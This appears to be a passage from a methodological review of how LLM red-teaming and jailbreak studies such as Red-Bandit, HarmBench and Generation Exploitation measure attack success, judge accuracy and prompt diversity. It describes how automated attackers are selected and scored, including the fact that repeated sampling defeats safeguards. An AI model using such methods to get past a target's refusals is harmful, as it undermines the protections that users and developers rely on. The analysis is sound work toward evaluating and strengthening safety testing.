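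Once the record exists, a tester can replay every selection rule on it thousands of times with the goals in different orders, using little extra computation. The comparison would then not depend on the luck of a single ordering. It should include uniform choice, rotation through all ten experts, testing each expert equally and then committing to the winner, and the best expert in hindsight. *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* suggests another control, which keeps the overall distribution of an adaptive method's choices but shuffles them across examples. In red-teaming, this would show whether a rule benefits from matching experts to particular goals or only from using good experts more often.

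Replaying cannot replace new data, however. Detecting a true gain of 2.9 points with 80% probability would take about 4,600 goals per version if each version had its own goals. Testing every version on the same goals would reduce that number, and adding targets would show whether the gain holds beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Training the ten experts three times from different random seeds would raise the total to 600,000 verdicts, but it would show whether the same style wins each time or one expert happened to turn out well. Running the untrained attacker with the same ten style instructions would show whether training reduces the value of selection.

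## Studies of whether the success and diversity figures are valid

Replaying 200,000 recorded verdicts would show how much selection adds only if most verdicts are right and all the success rates measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of jailbreaks often don't meet one or both of these conditions. The problem is more serious for a bandit, because wrong verdicts change which attacker it uses as well as its score.

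### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. If more patients are alive two years after starting a new drug than three years after starting an old one, that is no reason to prefer the new drug. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on what counts as success, which goals the tester draws, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate measures its own probability accurately. A large sample reduces only chance variation, so it does not help if either requirement is unmet.

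One of their examples is Generation Exploitation, a method by Huang and colleagues that changes only the target's sampling settings. Huang and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per goal and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while GCG got a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

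Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies per goal at every setting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose steeply with temperature, which controls how randomly the target picks its words. A higher temperature made success less likely on many goals, but on others it raised the chance of success per reply from almost zero to slightly more, which made at least one success in 49 replies much more likely.

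To test how far repetition alone can go, they then sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B chat and drew 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests, with about 50 attempts each. The best reached 88%, with a margin of error of 4 points, and most others stayed below 60% on this model.

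The two figures come from different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, although they expect the judges to agree on most replies. The requests were also unusually easy. Llama 2 7B had answered 31% of them at the first attempt in the earlier comparison, and many are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules if answered. Very high temperatures can also produce incoherent text, which may confuse a judge. The experiment therefore shows that repetition is a serious baseline, but not that the best jailbreak adds nothing.

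AdvBench's goals are more plainly harmful, so repetition would presumably achieve less there. But in a small check, Mazeika and colleagues searched Google for 20 randomly chosen AdvBench goals and found answers to half. Success on a goal whose answer is already online shows that the target failed to refuse, but not that its reply gives anyone much new ability to do harm.

### Attempts in Red-Bandit's comparisons

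Red-Bandit's AdvBench comparison allows every attacker ten prompts per goal, but Red-Bandit's rule has learned from up to 1,030 earlier replies by the time it reaches the last goal, while AdvPrompter and Atoxia learn nothing during the test. This advantage is legitimate, but it makes the score depend on the number of goals, so the same experts and rule could score differently with 20 goals or 1,000.

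A more basic problem with the HarmBench comparison is that the success rates are calculated differently. Mazeika and colleagues average over prompts, so an attacker that submits five prompts for a goal and succeeds with one gets 20% for that goal. Red-Bandit gets full credit for a goal if any of its 10 or 20 prompts works.

Ziakas and colleagues justify their budget by pointing out that PAIR and TAP also send the target 20 or more prompts to produce one successful test case. The numbers of queries are therefore similar, but the scoring differs. PAIR and TAP use their own judges during the search, and HarmBench's classifier scores only what they submit at the end. The same classifier scores all 20 of Red-Bandit's prompts, which gives Red-Bandit 20 chances to pass.

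Ziakas and colleagues do not state how many prompts per goal count for each competitor. GCG's results are probably averages over several prompts, because they include 8.7%, 73.3%, 80.2% and 85.2%, and a share of 200 goals must be a multiple of 0.5%. This evidence is not conclusive, since one of Red-Bandit's own figures, 95.9%, is not a multiple of 0.5% either. If GCG's 20% on Llama 2 7B is an average, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 20%, if it always succeeds on the same goals, to 89%, if attempts are independent, and Red-Bandit's 69% lies within that range.

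Red-Bandit's published results don't include two controls that would make the scores easier to interpret. One would submit the unmodified request as many times as the attackers try, to show how much they add to plain repetition. The other would give all the attempts to the best single expert, to show how much the other nine add.

The first control would probably fall well short of Red-Bandit on a well-protected target. A request that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. If the target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, repetition doesn't help, so the tester has to sample replies or make small random changes to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest such random changes as an even stronger baseline.

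The result of the second control is harder to predict. Under the Beta model used earlier for Atoxia and Red-Bandit, an expert that succeeds in half of its attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts on 97% of goals if the correlation between attempts at a goal were 0.17, and on 82% if it were 0.5. Nine further experts could therefore add 18 points or almost nothing.

Allowing many attempts can also hide differences between attackers. Tava's three attackers still differed in single-attempt success at the end of training, but all three reached 100% within eight attempts.

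### What each judge counts

Mazeika and colleagues propose testing a judge on three kinds of reply that are hard to classify. The table shows how two of Red-Bandit's judges would classify them if they worked exactly as designed. Keyword matching searches for refusal phrases, and Llama Guard classifies replies as safe or unsafe.

| Reply | Correct verdict | Keyword matching | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
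| Refuses, then does what the goal describes | Success | Failure | Success |
| A harmless paragraph | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Harmful, but unrelated to the goal | Failure | Success | Success |

HarmBench's classifier can in principle get all three right because it receives the goal along with the reply. The other two cannot, however accurate they are at their own tasks.

Red-Bandit's experts sometimes write prompts that drift from the goal, such as the historical prompt about controlling machines at a distance. A target could answer that prompt harmlessly, and keyword matching would still record a success. The more an expert drifts, the more this error would inflate its success rate.

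Ziakas and colleagues exclude GPT-4o, one of the judges in the original tests of Atoxia, because they say it often labels successful attacks as safe when the reply sounds harmless. In the one example they publish, the goal is a plan for stealing a car, which the expert presents as a hypothetical. The target responds with generic advice on researching vehicle theft, such as defining the scope, collecting data and running a regression. GPT-4o labelled this reply safe, but Ziakas and colleagues consider the request effectively satisfied.

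GPT-4o's verdict looks right, because the reply contains no plan and would teach a thief nothing. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has a labelling rule for such cases, which counts a reply as a refusal if it keeps the request's frame without its content. The researchers added the rule after seeing their first round of human labels, but it is sensible. Keyword matching would count the car reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

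The concern behind the exclusion is reasonable, because judges built on general-purpose models do miss real successes. But one disputed example cannot show how often GPT-4o is wrong, and it is weak support for dropping the judge altogether. Publishing both sets of scores, and human labels for a sample of the disagreements, would have been more informative.

### Measured error rates

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges' labels with human majority labels on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. Precision is the share of replies the judge labeled successful that people also labeled successful, and recall is the share of true successes that the judge found. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the number of true successes, 270.

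| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate on the same replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The success rate ranges from 3% to 53% depending only on the choice of judge. The three general-purpose models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their poor recall is weak evidence about GPT-4o's. The result for HarmBench's classifier is more directly relevant. The classifier found nearly all the true successes but also counted as successes about 16% of the replies that people rejected.

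JailbreakBench's developers found a higher false positive rate for HarmBench's classifier, 26.8%, in a comparison reprinted in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). Many of the false positives came from 100 harmless examples, which a red-teaming test would not normally include, though an expert that drifts from its goal could produce similar exchanges. HarmBench's classifier agreed with the reference labels on 78.3% of examples, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard and 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. Ziakas and colleagues report no error rate for the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard that guides Red-Bandit's choices.

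False positives accumulate when one success in k attempts is enough. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, independently each time, a goal on which every attempt fails would still count as a success 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 64% with 20. The actual inflation is probably much smaller, because real errors cluster on certain kinds of reply and a good classifier rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a success. Missed successes matter less as attempts increase, because the judge has to recognise only one, so ASR@20 still tends to be too high.

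Judges can err in either direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated evaluators against 600 human labels. The combination wrongly accepted only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones. The judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* accepted many replies that people had labelled refusals but missed few that complied. A tester therefore has to measure which way a particular judge errs.

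Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak by Andriushchenko and colleagues that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

### How judge error steers selection

Let α be an attacker's true success rate. Let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the false positive rate, the share of failures that it accepts. The expected measured rate is

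measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right on 80% of replies from each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mistakes on the second target are mostly false positives.

The same can happen with two experts. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of true successes from both:

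| Expert | True success rate | False positive rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 39% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 48% |

A bandit that learns from this judge will come to favour B, which produces ten fewer true successes in every 100 attempts. More attempts make the mistake more certain, because the bandit estimates the judge's success rate more precisely, not the true one. Its regret, calculated from the judge's scores, would approach zero per round, so the guarantees of bandit theory would hold while the bandit kept using the worse expert. This happens whenever B's false positive rate is above about 17%, so the rate does not have to be as high as 30%.

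The judge's error rate could plausibly differ between styles. A role play or a hypothetical can draw a long, cooperative reply with no harmful content, while a request in slang may more often draw either a plain refusal or a real answer. Ziakas and colleagues do not report error rates by style, so we can't tell whether these errors affected Red-Bandit's choices. The errors could also affect its diagnoses, since a style whose replies are often wrongly judged harmful would look like a weakness of the target.

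A rule that chooses the type of request faces a similar risk. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the true successes in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a target complied with 40% of attacks in both areas and false positives were equally rare, the measured success rate would be about nine percentage points higher in cybersecurity. A system such as Adaptive Instruction Composition, which selects requests as well as tactics, would then shift towards cybersecurity even though attacks succeed equally often in both areas.

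If the tester knows the error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 40% for A and 30% for B, which restores the correct order. Gao suggests a simpler correction, which is to multiply the measured rate by the judge's precision. On Gao's data this gives 44%, close to the 45% that people counted. But precision depends on how often attacks succeed. With the same classifier and a true success rate of 10%, the measured rate would be 24%, and multiplying it by the precision from Gao's data, 0.835, would give 20%, twice the true figure. A tester therefore has to measure precision separately for each expert, as Gao's advice to label a sample of the same data implies.

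### Whether a second judge would notice

Ziakas and colleagues rely on independent judges to expose an attacker that merely exploits Llama Guard. An independent judge can do this if its own errors do not depend on the style. For example, a second judge that accepts 90% of true successes and 5% of failures from both experts would score A at 39% and B at 30.5%. A tester who scored the same replies with both judges would see B's rate fall by more than 17 points and A's stay the same. To see this, the tester would need the scores for each expert, or at least both judges' totals. Ziakas and colleagues publish only the second judge's totals, which do not show a gap.

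The second judge may make the same mistakes as the first even if it was trained separately, because two classifiers can both label a response as compliant just because its tone is cooperative. If the second judge wrongly accepted 25% of B's failures, it would score B at 44.5% and confirm the wrong choice.

Keyword matching is an especially poor check on Llama Guard. There is no reason to expect a refusal phrase in a reply that Llama Guard wrongly labels unsafe, so keyword matching would usually accept the reply too. HarmBench's classifier is a better check because it takes the goal into account. But even a good second judge reveals the error only after the rule has used its attempts on the wrong expert.

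Human labels are the most direct test, and the sample need not be large. With 50 failed attempts from each expert, the difference between false positive rates of 5% and 30% would be clear, because the standard error of that 25-point difference is about seven points. To find 50 failures at these success rates, people would have to label roughly 70 to 85 replies per expert. Testing ten experts would take around 800 labels, not far above the numbers that Gao and *AI Security Leaderboard* used.

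### Style entropy rewards concentration

In Red-Bandit's ablation, adaptive choice lowered normalised style entropy from 0.98 to 0.65 with the untrained attacker and to 0.67 with the trained experts. With 10 styles, a normalised entropy of H is equivalent to using 10^H styles equally, so the effective number of styles fell from about 9.5 to between 4.5 and 4.7.

Any rule that learns to favour some styles will lower the entropy of its choices, so a low value shows only that the rule has concentrated those choices. Ziakas and colleagues mark lower values as better in their table, but a rule that always used the worst expert would score zero, the best possible value. The published style shares for GPT-4o imply an entropy of about 0.96 for UCB and 0.60 for ε-greedy. ε-greedy is therefore better by the table's standard, but UCB succeeded on more goals within ten attempts and used more styles.

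Entropy also measures variety among the labels in the experts' instructions, not among the styles of the finished prompts, so two experts that came to write in the same style would still count as two styles.

### Variety within a style

Self-BLEU and embedding distance are computed from the prompts themselves, but averaging over all experts can hide repetition. Suppose ten experts each write ten prompts for one goal, and the mean distance between prompts from different experts is 0.30. If each expert repeats one prompt word for word, the mean distance over all pairs is 0.27. If each expert's prompts differ from one another by 0.20 on average, the mean over all pairs is 0.29. The difference is only about 0.02 because just 450 of the 4,950 pairs come from the same expert.

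Calculating the distance separately for each expert and goal solves this problem, as Attack Diversity Retention does for a single attacker. Prompt length also complicates comparisons between experts. In Tava's untrained attackers, the shortest third of pairs had a mean distance of about 0.25 and the longest third about 0.20. An expert that writes short slang prompts could therefore appear more varied than one that writes long hypotheticals, even if both used equally few ideas. Comparing each expert with its own untrained version, at similar prompt lengths, reduces the effect of length.

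Counting near-duplicates is not an adequate measure of diversity, because paraphrases of one template can fall below the similarity cutoff. Tava's cutoff was a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the near-duplicate rate was only 13% to 21% by the end of training, although variety had fallen by more than a third. Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty with earlier replay buffers that admitted only sufficiently different prompts, where a strict threshold excluded good attacks and a loose one let in repetition.

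### What coverage depends on

Coverage is a more useful measure, but it depends on how finely the taxonomy divides the styles. On Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming's grid, an archive that fills every risk category for the five styles that change a request's wording, and none for the other six styles, covers 45% of the cells. Merging those five styles into one would reduce the same archive's coverage to one style in seven, or 14%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another taxonomy could change their absolute scores and leave a systematic test of this to future work.

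The result also depends on the model that labels the styles. Wang and colleagues checked their labels with a second model, but this could not show whether the categories are sensible, because both models had to give each prompt a single label from the same eleven styles. For example, a role play written in slang can fill only one cell, even though it belongs in two.

Like ASR@k, coverage rises with the number of attempts and accumulates errors, because a single prompt is enough to fill a cell. If the labelling model wrongly assigns 1% of prompts to a cell that the attacker never reaches, that cell has a 99% chance of appearing filled after 500 prompts. Requiring several prompts per cell, or having people check the prompt when a cell has only one, would make coverage more reliable. Comparisons also need the same number of prompts from each method.

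Even an accurate grid does not show which risks a target model handles worst. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmark authors do not match the difficulty of requests across categories, so a higher score for fraud than for hate speech may mean only that the fraud requests were milder.

### A minimum set of figures

A study that claims a benefit from selecting among trained experts should report at least the following:

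1. **Success by number of attempts.** Give ASR@1 and ASR@k for every attacker on the same goals, with the target's sampling settings and the number of replies that the rule has already learned from.
2. **Controls with the same k.** Include the unmodified request, the best single expert and uniform choice among the experts. Choose the best expert on separate goals, since choosing it on the test goals would inflate its score.
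3. **Judge error by style and target.** Give the true and false positive rates from human labels, and both raw and corrected success rates. For the same replies, report the scores of the judge that guided the rule and the judge that produced the final results.
4. **Results for each expert.** List attempts, successes and distinct goals reached, so that readers can tell an effective expert from one the rule happened to use often.
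5. **Variety within and across styles.** Report the distance between prompts for the same goal separately for each expert, alongside coverage, the full list of categories and the results from a second style judge.
6. **Uncertainty.** Give intervals that treat the goal, not the attempt, as the unit, and repeat the test with the goals in different orders.

Most of this work costs little compared with training the experts. With 104 goals and ten attempts each, the three controls require 3,120 replies, or about $31 at one cent per attempt. Labeling 800 replies would take one person a little over 13 hours at a minute each, and a second person should label at least some of the same replies to measure how often people disagree.
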